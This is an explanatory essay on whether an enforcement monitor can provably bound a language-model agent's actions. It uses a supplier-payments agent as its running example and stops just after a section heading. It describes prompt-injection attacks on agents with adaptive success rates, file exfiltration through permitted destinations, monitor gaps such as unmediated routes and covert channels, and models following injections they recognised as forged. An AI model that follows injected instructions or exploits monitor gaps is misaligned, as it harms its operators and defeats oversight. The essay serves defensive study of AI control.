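# Can an enforcement layer provably bound what a language-model agent does?

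## What the claim says and the terms it uses

A language-model agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as a web request, a payment or a file write. The program carries it out, and the model reads the result and proposes the next action. The model's output is partly random and outsiders can sometimes steer it, so developers often add a second program, called the monitor, that can block a proposed action before it is carried out. The question is whether the monitor can provably bound what the agent does.

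An enforcement layer can provably bound what a language-model agent does for any model, even one an attacker fully controls. The proof holds only if the enforcement path, meaning everything between the agent's proposal and the action, meets certain conditions. For most real systems, nobody has proved that it does. Developers have tested some of the conditions and assume the rest.

### The agent loop

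Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. A program picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The same prompt can therefore lead to different text on different runs.

To turn a language model into an agent, a developer describes some tools in the prompt and sets a format for calling them. Suppose a company has an agent that pays its suppliers. The model reads an invoice from the inbox and generates text that names a payment tool, an account and an amount. The surrounding program uses the format to find the call in the text, then executes it. It appends the bank's reply to the context, the text the model reads on its next turn. The loop repeats until the model gives a final answer or the program stops it.

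The text a model generates changes nothing outside the agent until the program executes a call. When the program executes a call, any action that changes or contacts something outside the agent is an *effect*. The *trace* is the finite sequence of effects that took place. An analyst can study effects without examining the model's reasoning. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026), a formal study of agents that test websites for security flaws, treats the agent as an untrusted random component and assumes nothing about its goals.

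### Prompt injection, and why a lower rate is not a bound

The operator's instructions, the invoice and the bank's reply all reach the model as one sequence of tokens. An attacker can exploit this through *prompt injection*, which means hiding instructions in content the agent reads so that the model follows them. For example, an invoice might contain an instruction to pay a different account. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), treats the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that someone without its privileges can manipulate into using them. In December 2025 the NCSC warned that such attacks may never be totally mitigated, according to Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection*.

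Developers train models to disregard injected instructions and set filters to catch them. Both measures make bad actions rarer. *How we contain Claude across products* (2026), an engineering account from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that injection attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 in one benchmark succeeded about 0.1% of the time with a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses. Anthropic writes that such measures "shape only what the agent tends to do". At a success rate of 0.1%, an attacker who made a thousand independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

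Real attackers also learn from failure, so tests with fixed attacks can greatly understate how often attacks succeed. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested seven agents on 1,024 tasks, using injections collected mostly from live websites. Replayed word for word, the injections succeeded on 0.49–4.00% of tasks. When a program could revise each injection in up to 64 attempts, success rose to 30.66% against Claude Sonnet 5, the most resistant agent, and 95.41% against Kimi K2, the least resistant. Against GPT-5.5, it rose from 0.49% to 65.23%. Some of these attacks aimed only to make the agent give a false answer. For attacks that required the agent to change something in an application, success rates were lower, at 7.90% to 91.41%, but still far from a bound on what the agents do.

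Filters can also wrongly flag harmless pages. GPT-6 Astra, the best general-purpose model that Chen and colleagues prompted to act as a detector, flagged 13.82–15.10% of them, while a small detector that they trained for the job flagged 1.35–7.40%. A model that can recognise an attack may still follow it. In 74.15% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged that injection as an attack in a separate test. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) reports that this can happen within a single response. In 25 of 509 executed calls in a logged re-run, the model stated that a claim before it was forged and made the call anyway. Other models in that study did hold back once they had noticed a forgery, but no defence in the prompt worked across all the models.

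Two preprints claim that the problem is one of principle. According to *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026), no mechanism that works only inside the model's shared internal representation can guarantee the separation of instructions from data. The theorem needs two assumptions that exclude degenerate models, and it rules out perfect prevention but not useful reduction. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) considers a wrapper that rewrites prompts before the model receives them. If the wrapper is continuous (similar prompts get similar rewrites) and leaves every safe prompt unchanged, it must also leave unchanged some prompt on the boundary of the safe region that is not itself safe. This is because the set of prompts that a continuous wrapper leaves unchanged contains all its limit points, while the safe region does not. The theorem doesn't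 cover filters that reject prompts outright, because rejection is discontinuous, nor does it cover training or changes to the model's architecture. The measured rates are probably a better reason for doubt than these theorems.

A monitor avoids the problem because it does not have to distinguish instructions from data. If the account on the doctored invoice is not on the company's approved list, the monitor blocks the payment, whether the model requested it because of deception, a malfunction or a harmful goal.

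### The monitor and its three requirements

The idea is half a century old. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported to the US Air Force on computers that people with different security clearances had to share. Anderson's panel worried about a malicious user with legitimate access who could write and run his own programs. An agent is in much the same position because it has real permissions inside the system and nobody can guarantee what it will produce.

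Anderson's answer was the *reference monitor*, which checks every reference a program makes to data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. He set three requirements for any mechanism that does this. It must be tamper-proof, since anyone who can alter the check can defeat it. The system must always invoke it, and any program allowed to skip the check becomes part of the security machinery and must meet the same standards. It must also be small enough that someone can analyze and test it and be sure the analysis and tests are complete, because otherwise nobody knows whether the check works in all cases.

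Anderson gave a Honeywell computer of the day as an example of a system that fails these requirements. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the operating system mostly ran without that confinement when it acted on the user's behalf. The operating system could not count as the monitor either, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too large to analyse. An agent framework that checks calls to outside tools but not to its built-in tools also lets some operations bypass its checks, as the Honeywell machine did. Anderson also said that if a team of hired attackers fails to get into a system, its security is still unknown.

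Three years later, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) included the requirement that the check always run in a list of eight design principles, under the name *complete mediation*. For an agent, it means that no effect can happen without passing the monitor. The check has to cover start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running. The paper adds that the system needs a foolproof way to identify who made each request, and that a designer who stores the result of an earlier check to save time must update it whenever permissions change. Start-up is still sometimes left unchecked. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in its coding agent that let code run before the user had agreed to anything.

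Two more of their principles apply directly to monitors. Access should be refused unless explicitly permitted, because a mistake in a list of permissions tends to block something and prompt a complaint, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through and may go unnoticed. The mechanism should also be simple, because ordinary users never try unwanted access paths, so normal use doesn't reveal them.

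Builders of agent monitors now cite the 1972 requirements by name. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes a monitor, ARM, that runs as the only proxy between a model and its tools, and claims that it meets all three. The claim of complete mediation holds "under the deployment model", that is, if whoever installs ARM leaves the agent no other route to the tools. To support the claim of verifiability, the paper points to ARM's pipeline of four deterministic layers, which one can analyse and test separately. This separation makes a complete analysis easier, but Anderson required that somebody be able to assure that the analysis is complete.

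### Four things "bounded" may mean

A claim that an agent is bounded may be about which effects occur, how much of each occurs, what information leaves, or what harm follows. A monitor can control which effects occur and how much of each, but only part of what information leaves. It can limit harm only indirectly, by limiting the other three.

The paying agent's *policy*, the written rule that sets out which sequences of effects the monitor allows, might permit payments only to forty approved suppliers. The monitor compares each proposed payment with the list. To enforce a limit on quantity, say £20,000 a day, it only needs to keep a running total as well. The main example in David and colleagues has the same form. An agent that tests a client's website may make two kinds of web request (GET and HEAD), only to the client's own subdomains, and no more than 10,000 in all. They class both sorts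 of limit as provable, even when the attacker sees everything the agent sends, provided the monitor mediates every effect.

Information is harder to bound because permitted actions can carry it. A monitor can enforce a rule that vulnerability reports go only to the operator's dashboard if every outgoing message carries a correct label of its contents and destination. The guarantee of David and colleagues covers those declared flows, but not content hidden inside a permitted message or signals in the timing of permitted actions, which are covert channels. Data can also leak without a covert channel. One Anthropic product let its agent contact Anthropic's servers, which the agent needed to do to work. An outside report showed that instructions in a malicious file could make the agent upload a user's files to an attacker's account on those servers. The request went through because the destination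 was on the approved list.

Harm depends on facts that the monitor may not have access to. If one of the forty approved suppliers sends a false invoice and the agent pays it, the company loses money even though the trace satisfies every clause of the policy. The daily limit caps this loss at £20,000 a day, but it doesn't prevent the agent from leaving a supplier unpaid or making a payment that should have waited for a lawyer.

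### What "provably" requires

David and colleagues prove that for every finite sequence of proposals, whatever produced it, the effects their monitor allows satisfy the policy. This is the soundness theorem, and they confirmed it with Lean 4, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step. The theorem describes a mathematical monitor. To apply it to a running system, they assume that every effect of the kinds they model reaches the monitor before it happens and is correctly described, that refused effects do not happen, and that the description includes every disclosure the operator wants to control. They call these assumptions "deployment obligations, not mechanized lemmas". Anderson made the same division in 1972, when he asked for a proof that the model of a system is secure and a separate demonstration that the system as built corresponds to the model.

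A guarantee's *trusted computing base* is the set of parts that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. A part can be "trusted" in this sense even if nobody has found it reliable. David and colleagues include three things: the monitor's code, the points at which the system intercepts effects, and the policy. The language model is outside the trusted computing base, so nobody has to understand it or vouch for it, which is the main attraction of the approach. The policy differs from the other two parts because the theorem remains true even if the policy contains a mistake, but the monitor then enforces the wrong rule.

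Engineers can narrow the gap between the proof and the running program. In *Agenra* (2026), the Lean code that decides live calls is the same code whose properties the developers proved. Users must still take a lot on trust: the Python program that translates each call for the Lean core, the declarations of where data came from, the scanners' results, and the tools' behaviour. When a rule requires human approval, the monitor checks that an approval exists and uses it up, but it cannot check whether the reviewer judged well.

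Saltzer and Schroeder warned that attention to mechanisms that are logically impossible to defeat can create false confidence in the system around them, because preventing all unauthorised use is a negative requirement, and proving it means showing that every possible threat has been anticipated. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies and found no system with formally grounded guarantees for whole tasks. Runtime monitoring was the most mature approach, but its guarantees covered only single steps or short horizons. They rated the certainty of the evidence as very low for seven of the field's nine principal claims. The obstacle is the scarcity of policies that capture what it means for a whole task to go safely, together with evidence that the theorem's premises hold. Length is not an obstacle, since the soundness theorem applies to traces of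 any finite length.

Anyone who claims that a monitor provably bounds an agent therefore owes an argument for each of the following:

1. The policy is a rule that a monitor can enforce by refusing effects, and it captures what the operator wants. Logic can settle whether the rule is enforceable; only people can judge whether it is the right one.
2. The monitor decides each proposal by the policy and the trace so far, and lets through only what the policy allows. Given this, soundness follows for every output that the model could sample.
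3. Mediation is complete. This is a fact about one particular installation, and the evidence for it lies in how that installation isolates the agent.
4. Event extraction, the step that turns a raw call into the description the monitor judges, matches the effect that actually follows.
5. For any claim about information, the policy covers the routes by which data could leave, and somebody has estimated what can still escape through permitted actions.
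6. The monitor's code does what the proof supposes, as do the operating system and hardware under it, and the agent cannot alter any of them.
7. The operator can live with the worst that the policy permits. No proof supplies this, because it depends on what the operator stands to lose and how much useful work a tighter policy would block.

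## Writing a bound that a monitor can enforce

Suppose the company replaces the paying agent's £20,000 daily limit with a tighter policy. The agent may pay only the 40 suppliers on the company's list. It may make at most 10 payments a day, of at most £2,000 each and £10,000 in total. A monitor can enforce this policy exactly, but no monitor, however well engineered, can enforce "finish the task", because of the form of that rule.

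### Safety and liveness

A rule is a *property* if whether a trace satisfies it depends on that trace alone. The theory of monitors also covers infinite traces, because some programs never stop.

A *safety property* is one whose violations always happen within finite time and can't be undone. Formally, P is a safety property if every trace σ that violates P has a finite prefix σ′ (an opening stretch of σ) such that every trace beginning with σ′ also violates P. If the agent pays a supplier £2,500, the trace up to and including that payment is such a prefix. A refund the next day doesn't undo the violation, because the policy limits what the agent pays, not the company's net loss.

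A *liveness property* is one that every finite trace can be extended to satisfy. "Eventually pay every valid invoice" is a liveness property because the agent can still pay an invoice no matter how long it has delayed. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property. An operator can therefore split "pay every valid invoice and never exceed the limits" and give the monitor only the limits.

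Schneider concluded in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that a monitor can enforce only safety properties if all it can do is watch a program and stop it before a forbidden step. The monitor observes a single run, so the rule must be a property, meaning that each run satisfies or violates it regardless of other runs. If a partial trace violates the rule now but would satisfy it after one more step, the monitor must still reject it, because the program might halt before taking that step. The monitor must also reject a bad run after finitely many steps, or it would never stop that run. A rule that meets all of these conditions is a safety property.

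A monitor for a strict policy therefore also enforces every looser one. For example, a monitor that refuses everything enforces any policy that permits doing nothing. Such a monitor is *sound*, meaning that it lets through only traces that satisfy the policy, but it is not *transparent*, because it doesn't leave good traces unchanged. It also follows that two monitors in a row enforce both policies, so the company could put the supplier list in one and the money limits in the other. If the monitors refuse individual payments and let the agent continue, the money monitor should come second, because otherwise it will count payments that the list monitor then refuses.

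### The accounts agent's policy as an automaton

Schneider specified enforceable policies with a *security automaton*, which has a set of states, one or more of them initial, and a transition function. The function takes the current state and the step the program is about to take, and gives the possible next states. If there are none, the monitor stops the program. His first example forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The automaton for this policy has two states, "no file read" and "file read". Reading a file moves it from the first state to the second, which has no transition for sending.

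A diagram with two states can't express a policy about sums of money. Schneider instead keeps the state in variables and writes each transition as a condition with an update. The accounts agent's policy needs a list L of the 40 suppliers' accounts, a running total s of money paid today and a count n of today's payments. Both s and n start at zero.

| Event | Condition | Decision and new state |
|---|---|---|
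| Agent proposes to pay amount *a* to account *x* | *x* is in L, and 0 < *a* ≤ £2,000, and *s* + *a* ≤ £10,000, and *n* + 1 ≤ 10 | Allow; *s* becomes *s* + *a* and *n* becomes *n* + 1 |
| Agent proposes to read the invoice inbox | None | Allow; no change |
| Midnight passes | None | *s* and *n* become 0 |
| Agent proposes anything else, or a payment that fails the condition | None | Refuse; no change |

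The condition 0 < *a* is easy to forget, but without it a malformed payment of minus £5,000 would lower the running total and allow £5,000 more in payments. The limit on the daily total is also needed, because the other two limits alone would permit ten payments of £2,000, or £20,000 a day. If amounts are counted in pence, the variables have about 11 million possible combinations of values, which is finite but too many to draw in a diagram.

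Because the totals reset at midnight, the agent can pay £10,000 at 23:59 and another £10,000 two minutes later without breaking the policy. If the company means £10,000 in any 24 hours, the monitor has to store the time and amount of each payment from the past 24 hours instead of two totals. If the count limit also applies to any 24 hours, that list never has more than ten entries. Both versions are safety properties, so the theory gives no reason to prefer either.

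The monitor must also add the payment to its totals at the right time. In the table, it does so when it allows the payment, before the bank replies. *Agenra* follows the same order and never subtracts a failed call from the total. A monitor that waited for confirmation would count too little if the bank took the money but its reply got lost. The drawback of counting early is that failed payments use up part of the day's allowance. Dyad, an open-source app builder studied in *Agenra*, refunds its agent's message quota when a message fails, which is reasonable for chat messages but riskier for money.

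Schneider's monitor ends the program at the first attempted violation, while the monitor in the table refuses one payment and lets the agent continue. Schneider considered this variation and concluded that it doesn't change which policies a monitor can enforce.

### Wishes that fail the test

"Finish the task" is a liveness property, meaning it requires something to happen eventually. The agent might always finish later, so there is never a moment when refusing an action would enforce the rule. Refusing actions also can't make an agent act. Schneider's closest approximation was a policy for a seller who has taken a customer's money. The automaton refuses every step except delivering the service, but the seller can still do nothing.

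A monitor can't enforce "Do not deceive" because it can't distinguish a trace that satisfies the rule from one that violates it. An agent might tell a supplier that a payment will arrive on Friday because it believes this or because it wants the supplier to stop asking, and the message is the same either way. David and colleagues make this point about malicious intent in general. If an honest model and a hostile one produce the same observable events, no monitor that judges events can tell them apart. A monitor can enforce a requirement that a person approve each message to a supplier, but then the person has to detect the deception.

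"Reveal nothing" is a condition on the whole set of possible runs, so it isn't a property in the technical sense, which is a condition that each run meets or fails on its own. Suppose the agent knows whether the company is about to be sold, and it pays supplier A before supplier B if the answer is yes and B before A if it is no. Either run looks like an ordinary morning's payments, and an observer learns something only because the order would have been different had the secret been different. Computer scientists express this kind of requirement as noninterference. A monitor can't enforce it directly because it observes only one run. It can instead enforce a stricter safety property that guarantees nothing is revealed, such as no outgoing action at all after the agent has read the secret, but this also blocks many harmless runs.

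### Monitors that delay or add actions

Some monitors can do more than stop a program. In *More Enforceable Security Policies*, Bauer, Ligatti and Walker (2002) described automata that suppress single actions, automata that insert actions, and *edit automata*, which do both. This extra power does not always make more policies enforceable. They proved that if a program may produce any sequence of actions, an automaton that can insert actions but must pass good ones through as they occur still enforces only safety properties.

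A monitor can enforce more policies if it may also delay the program's actions. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) drops the requirement that the monitor keep step with the program. The monitor must still output a good trace unchanged in the end, but it may hold parts of it back until later. Edit automata can then enforce every reasonable policy in a class that includes all safety properties, some liveness properties and some properties that are neither.

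The rule that every payment must have a matching ledger entry isn't a safety property, because a trace that ends just after a payment violates it, but the same trace with the entry added satisfies it. A monitor that can only allow or refuse actions can't enforce this rule without also blocking valid runs. If it allows the payment, the agent may stop before writing the entry, and if it refuses, it blocks runs that would have satisfied the rule. A monitor that can delay actions holds the payment until the agent proposes the entry, then releases both.

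The automata process a sequence of actions that the program attempts, but a language-model agent chooses each action after reading the result of the last one. An agent that waits for the bank's confirmation before it writes to the ledger will wait forever unless the monitor reports that the payment is pending. The monitor could insert the ledger entry itself, but it can't insert every action. Bauer and colleagues give the example of two parties who must exchange signed documents. If one refuses to sign, the monitor can't sign for it without its private key.

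Rewriting the rule is often simpler. "No payment without an earlier matching entry" is a safety property, so an ordinary monitor can enforce it. The worst remaining outcome is an entry with no payment, which an accountant can correct. The monitor of David and colleagues can only allow or refuse actions, so its policies have to take this form.

### Events the monitor can see but not prevent

Schneider noted that monitors can't enforce some safety properties. "No customer waits more than 60 seconds" is a safety property, because once a customer has waited 61 seconds, nothing can undo the violation. But the violation happens when time passes, which a monitor can't prevent.

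Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), built this distinction into the theory. They divided events into controllable ones, which the monitor can prevent, and ones that it can only observe. Clock ticks are in the second group, as are system failures and, for most monitors, an administrator's changes to people's permissions. They then proved that a monitor can enforce a policy exactly when three conditions hold:

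1. Every violating trace has a finite prefix that nothing can repair and that does not end in an event the monitor can only observe.
2. An algorithm can decide, for any finite trace, whether it is the beginning of some permitted trace.
3. The empty trace satisfies the policy, so that the system hasn't already broken the rule before it does anything.

Two of their examples show that rules with similar wording can differ in whether a monitor can enforce them. "After a failure, no login for three time units" is enforceable because the monitor can observe the failure, count ticks and refuse logins until enough time has passed. "Deliver within three time units of a request" is not, because the fourth tick without a delivery breaks the rule and the monitor can't stop the clock. Similarly, a monitor for the accounts agent can enforce "no payment to a supplier within 24 hours of a change to its bank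 details" but not "pay every invoice within 30 days". Adding a deadline to "finish the task" therefore turns it into a safety property without making it enforceable.

The accounts policy meets all three conditions. Only a payment can break it, midnight only resets the totals, and checking a trace takes simple arithmetic. Rewording it as "No more than £10,000 leaves the account each day" would make it unenforceable if the company's staff can also pay from the account by a route that the monitor observes but doesn't control. The company can still have the monitor count staff payments towards the total and refuse any payment by the agent that would take it over £10,000. This limits what the agent adds but doesn't stop the staff from overspending.

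Basin and colleagues showed that for policies written as finite-state automata, an algorithm can decide whether a monitor could enforce them and, if so, construct the monitor. The problem is PSPACE-complete, so the memory required grows only polynomially with the size of the policy, but the running time may grow exponentially. Automata with an unlimited stack can express rules such as "undo every step in reverse order after a failure", but no algorithm can decide for all such automata whether a monitor could enforce the policy.

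### A general form for policies

The accounts table fits one agent. David and colleagues give a more general form, which they call an alignment contract, and their monitor allows an event only if it passes five checks:

- Scope: the target of the event, such as a network address or a file, is one that the contract covers.
- Allowed effects: the contract lists this type of action, with these parameters, as permitted.
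- Forbidden effects: the contract doesn't also list it as forbidden. Where the two lists conflict, the prohibition wins.
- Budgets: for each resource that the contract limits, the cost of this event plus the cost of all earlier ones stays within the limit.
- Disclosure: each flow of data that the event declares goes from a class of data to a destination that the contract permits for it.

A trace satisfies the contract if every event in it passes these checks against the events before it. Every violation is therefore permanent, because later events can't change the result of an earlier check.

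To write a contract, the operator must settle questions that ordinary instructions leave open. In the website-testing example, the client's brief permits tests on all of its subdomains, but one of them might point to another company's servers. A page inside the scope might also redirect the agent to a similar-looking domain outside it. David and colleagues let the agent make the first request, since its target is in scope, and refuse the request that would follow the redirect. Without a separate list of approved hosts, the monitor will also block scripts and images that pages load from other companies.

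The accounts policy nearly fits. Its scope is the 40 accounts and the invoice inbox, its allowed effects are payments of up to £2,000 and reads of the inbox, and its budgets are £10,000 and 10 payments. But budgets in the formal core cover the whole job and never reset, and David and colleagues leave daily or sliding limits to an extension. To get a daily limit, the company could start a fresh contract with an empty trace every midnight. The program that does this would be part of the trusted computing base, since a fault in it could reset the budgets early.

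When a company-wide contract and a departmental one both apply, they can be combined into a single contract that takes the targets both cover, the effects both allow, everything either forbids and the smaller of each pair of budgets. Any trace that satisfies the combined contract satisfies both originals, as long as the two limit the same resources, measure costs in the same way and use the same declarations of data flows. For example, the guarantee fails if one contract counts payments with tax and the other counts them without.

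David and colleagues also try to identify which rules a monitor can enforce. They assume that the monitor sees only certain attributes of each event, such as a request's destination, method and size, but not its contents. A rule is *observable* if two traces that look the same to the monitor always get the same verdict. Under their boundary theorem, a monitor can enforce a rule exactly when the rule is observable and each violation has a finite bad prefix.

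The theorem assumes two proof obligations that together amount to its conclusion. The first is that every rule the monitor enforces has both features, and the second is that the monitor enforces every rule that has both. The paper acknowledges that the theorem is a schema, and that it would be a new characterization only if someone proved the obligations separately.

Part of the first obligation is easy to prove. Suppose a sound and transparent monitor enforces a rule and can't distinguish between two traces. If the first trace satisfies the rule, the monitor allows every event in it, because the monitor is transparent. It also allows every event in the second, because it decides only by what it observes. Since the monitor is sound, the second trace must satisfy the rule too. The other obligation can't hold for an arbitrary monitor, because a monitor built for one rule doesn't enforce a different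 one, so somebody has to build the right monitor for each rule. David and colleagues have done so for contracts that follow the five checks. For other rules, the boundary is more useful as a checklist than as a guarantee.

### The undecidability objection

There is a well-known argument that no enforcement layer can provably bound what an agent does. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will ever misbehave, and an agent that can write and run code is as hard to predict as any program. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman found such a limit for access-rights systems in 1976, and Alfonseca and others used similar reasoning in 2021 to argue against the possibility of containing a superintelligent machine.

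David and colleagues give a version for agents that acquire new tools. For any program and input, one can build a tool that simulates the program on that input and attempts a forbidden action if and only if the simulation halts. An algorithm that could decide whether any given tool will ever attempt a forbidden action would therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing proved no algorithm can do. The Lean proof assumes that such a construction exists and derives undecidability from it, while the paper gives the construction itself in prose.

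The argument is correct, but a monitor doesn't need to predict whether the simulation will end. It can let the tool run and block the forbidden action if the simulation ends and the tool proposes it. The accounts monitor checks the next payment by looking up one account and making a few comparisons. David and colleagues prove that their five checks are decidable as long as each condition in the contract is, and the time per event doesn't grow with the length of the trace if the monitor stores running totals.

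This reply works only if the monitor can enforce the policy by checking present facts. A policy that forbids "any payment that will lead to harm" requires the monitor to predict again. So does a policy that treats "run this script" as a single effect, because the monitor would have to judge the program itself. The operator can instead approve particular scripts, which David and colleagues identify by a hash (a fingerprint computed from the file), or ensure that the monitor also checks whatever the script tries to do.

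The objection rules out a test that certifies arbitrary tools in advance, accepting every harmless one and rejecting every harmful one. A cautious analysis that rejects every harmful tool is still possible, but it will also reject some harmless ones. A developer can also prove that one particular tool is safe. Schneider describes proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with a proof that the recipient's computer checks before running the program. For tools without such a proof, David and colleagues require a sandbox (an isolated environment) in which the tool can act only through the monitor.

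### Revising a policy

A policy change that looks more permissive can stop an agent from doing its job. *Agenra* gives a small example. Its monitor keeps an ordered list of permissions, each good for a limited number of uses, and counts each action against the first permission that matches and has a use left. Suppose the first permission allows one deletion of file B and the second allows one deletion of file A. A developer then widens the first to cover either file. If the agent deletes A and then tries to delete B, the monitor now blocks the second deletion, because deleting A used up the first permission and the remaining one covers only A.

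| The agent deletes | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| B, then A | Both allowed | Both allowed |
| A, then B | Both allowed | B refused |
| A, then A again | Second refused | Both allowed |

After the change, deleting A uses up the widened permission, so the agent cannot then delete B. The change also lets the agent delete A twice, which the original policy did not allow. The problem is easy to miss because every single deletion that was possible before is still possible, and a test run that happens to delete B first succeeds. The change preserved four of the six legitimate workflows that the researchers had defined.

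A better rule for choosing which permission to use up wouldn't solve this in general. Suppose one permission covers A or B, another covers A or C, and the agent starts with A. Using up the first permission would block a legitimate B next, and using up the second would block a legitimate C, but the monitor has to choose before the next step is known. *Agenra* takes this result from Barth and Mitchell's work on digital-rights licences.

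Its own answer is to check each revision before anyone installs it. The checker looks for a proof that, at every step of every workflow, the new permissions authorize any action the old ones authorized. The researchers tried it on 51 revisions, including all 24 orderings of a four-permission policy. The checker certified all 21 revisions that preserved the legitimate workflows and none of the 30 that broke one. The researchers wrote these revisions themselves and caution that the set doesn't represent real maintenance work. They also tested one outside change, Dyad's increase of a message quota from five to ten, which the checker certified. The proofs assume that the agent makes one call at a time and that outside services respond in the same way under both policies.

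A certificate of this kind shows only whether old workflows still work. In an application where an agent sends a report to one recipient, raising the send quota from one to two preserved every workflow but also permitted a second approved send, which was supposed to be forbidden. Someone revising a policy has to check separately that it still forbids what it should.

The accounts policy avoids the problem with the two files because its payments count toward shared totals rather than relying on competing permissions. David and colleagues prove that a trace that satisfies a tighter contract also satisfies a looser one with the same accounting, so raising a limit never blocks a sequence of payments that the old policy allowed in full. But if the old policy refused a payment, raising a limit can cause the monitor to refuse later payments that it previously allowed. Suppose the agent proposes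 one payment of £5,000 and then five of £2,000. Under the original policy, the monitor refuses the first and allows the other five. If the company raises the limit for a single payment to £5,000, the monitor allows the first payment and the next two, then refuses the last three because they would exceed the daily limit. The company can find such cases by replaying its logs, including refused proposals, against the new limits before installing them.

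## The proof, and what the model's randomness changes

The accounts monitor checks each proposed payment against the supplier list and the day's totals. This check alone lets us prove in a few lines that the payments it allows never break the policy, however the model behaves. The model's randomness still matters when someone applies the proof to a running system, because a capable agent may be able to make one of its premises false.

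### The soundness theorem

In David and colleagues' definition, a run of the monitor starts with an empty trace. The monitor takes the agent's proposals one at a time and checks each against the policy and the trace so far. If the proposal passes, the monitor allows the effect and adds it to the end of the trace. If it fails, the monitor blocks the effect and leaves the trace unchanged.

The soundness theorem is that for every finite sequence of proposals, the resulting trace satisfies the policy. The proof is by induction on the number of proposals:

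1. Before the agent proposes anything, the trace is empty. It contains no events, so no event in it breaks the policy.
2. Now suppose that the trace satisfies the policy after *k* proposals, and the agent makes one more.
3. If the monitor refuses the new proposal, the trace doesn't change, so it still satisfies the policy.
4. If the monitor allows it, the new event has passed the check against the trace so far. Every earlier event passed its own check against the events before it, and adding an event at the end doesn't change what came before. So every event in the longer trace passes its check, which is what it means for a trace to satisfy the policy.
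5. The trace therefore satisfies the policy after *k* + 1 proposals, and by repetition after any finite number.

The proof requires the monitor to check a proposal and update the trace in a single operation. Suppose the day's total is £9,900 and the agent sends two payments of £100 at the same moment. If two copies of the monitor both read £9,900 before either updates it, both will allow the payment and the total will be £10,100, which is over the limit. The theorem would still be true, but it wouldn't apply to the company's system, because it covers only a monitor that handles proposals one at a time.

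A real agent reads each refusal and tries something different, so its proposals aren't fixed in advance. The theorem still applies because the monitor's decisions never depend on later proposals. Once a run is over, the agent's proposals form a fixed list, and the theorem holds for that list. If the agent never stops, the theorem holds for every finite stretch of the run.

### A run of the accounts agent

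Suppose the agent has made five payments today, four of £2,000 and one of £1,900. The running total *s* is £9,900 and the count *n* is 5.

| Event | Check | Decision | *s* and *n* afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes £150 to a listed supplier | £9,900 + £150 is more than £10,000 | Refuse | £9,900 and 5 |
| Agent proposes £100 to a listed supplier | £9,900 + £100 is exactly £10,000, and this is the sixth payment | Allow | £10,000 and 6 |
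| Midnight passes | None | None | £0 and 0 |
| Agent proposes £100 to an unlisted supplier | The account is not on the list | Refuse | £0 and 0 |

The monitor leaves the refused £150 out of the total. If it had counted that payment, it would have refused the £100 as well. The trace would still have satisfied the policy, but the monitor would have blocked a legitimate payment.

### Why the randomness drops out

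The theorem covers every sequence of proposals, so it doesn't matter how likely each one is. Every sequence the model might produce leads to a trace that satisfies the policy. The probabilities of those sequences may be unknown, but they sum to 1, so the probability of a satisfying trace is also 1.

A prompt injection, a new version of the model or a different sampling method can change how likely each sequence is, but none of them can make the monitor allow a trace that breaks the policy. The company can therefore replace the model without redoing the proof, provided the new model has no more access to the system than the old one.

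The argument so far covers only the monitor's trace, which is a list of records. To conclude anything about real payments, we must also assume that the monitor receives a correct description of every effect before it happens. David and colleagues call this the Effect Observability Assumption and state it for a fixed list of effect classes. For their website-testing agent, these are network requests, file operations and program execution.

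Whether the assumption can hold depends on where the monitor runs. A hook in the operating system's kernel can identify which server an encrypted web request is going to, but not whether the request is a GET or a POST. Enforcing a policy that permits only GET and HEAD therefore requires a monitor that reads the request before encryption.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) writes this kind of premise as a mathematical relation between the state of the world and the recorded state. The relation holds when the record validly describes the world, even if the description is partial or cautious. For example, a recorded upper bound on spending can validly describe several different amounts actually charged. The accounts monitor's running total is such a bound, because the monitor counts each payment when allowing it. If the bank then rejects a £500 payment, the total can be £9,900 on a day when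 only £9,400 left the account. As long as the total is never lower than the real spending, a £10,000 limit on the total also limits the spending.

### What the theorem implies about probability

Let V be the event that the real effects violate the policy, and let F be the event that at least one premise fails. The theorem rules out V when every premise holds, so V can happen only if F does. Therefore

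P(V) ≤ P(F).

If there are several premises, P(F) is at most the sum of their probabilities of failure, whether or not the failures are independent. Suppose the company thinks there is a 2% chance that the agent has an unmonitored route to the bank this year, a 1% chance that some payment reaches the monitor with a wrong description, and a 1% chance that the monitor's code has a relevant bug. The chance of a violation this year is then at most 4%. These numbers are invented, and in practice somebody would have to estimate them by judgement, because there is no standard way to measure them.

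The true probability could be much lower than the bound, because a premise can fail without a violation occurring. For example, the agent may have an unmonitored route to the bank and never use it.

A filter that catches most bad actions gives a different kind of assurance. Suppose it misses each bad action with probability *p*, independently of the others. It catches all of *n* bad actions with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one miss is

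1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For *p* = 0.001, this is 9.5% after 100 bad actions, 63% after 1,000 and more than 99.99% after 10,000. Many of a monitor's premises don't become more likely to fail as the agent takes more actions. For example, if the agent has no unmonitored route to the bank, making a thousand more payments won't create one.

### Why measured attack rates don't follow the formula

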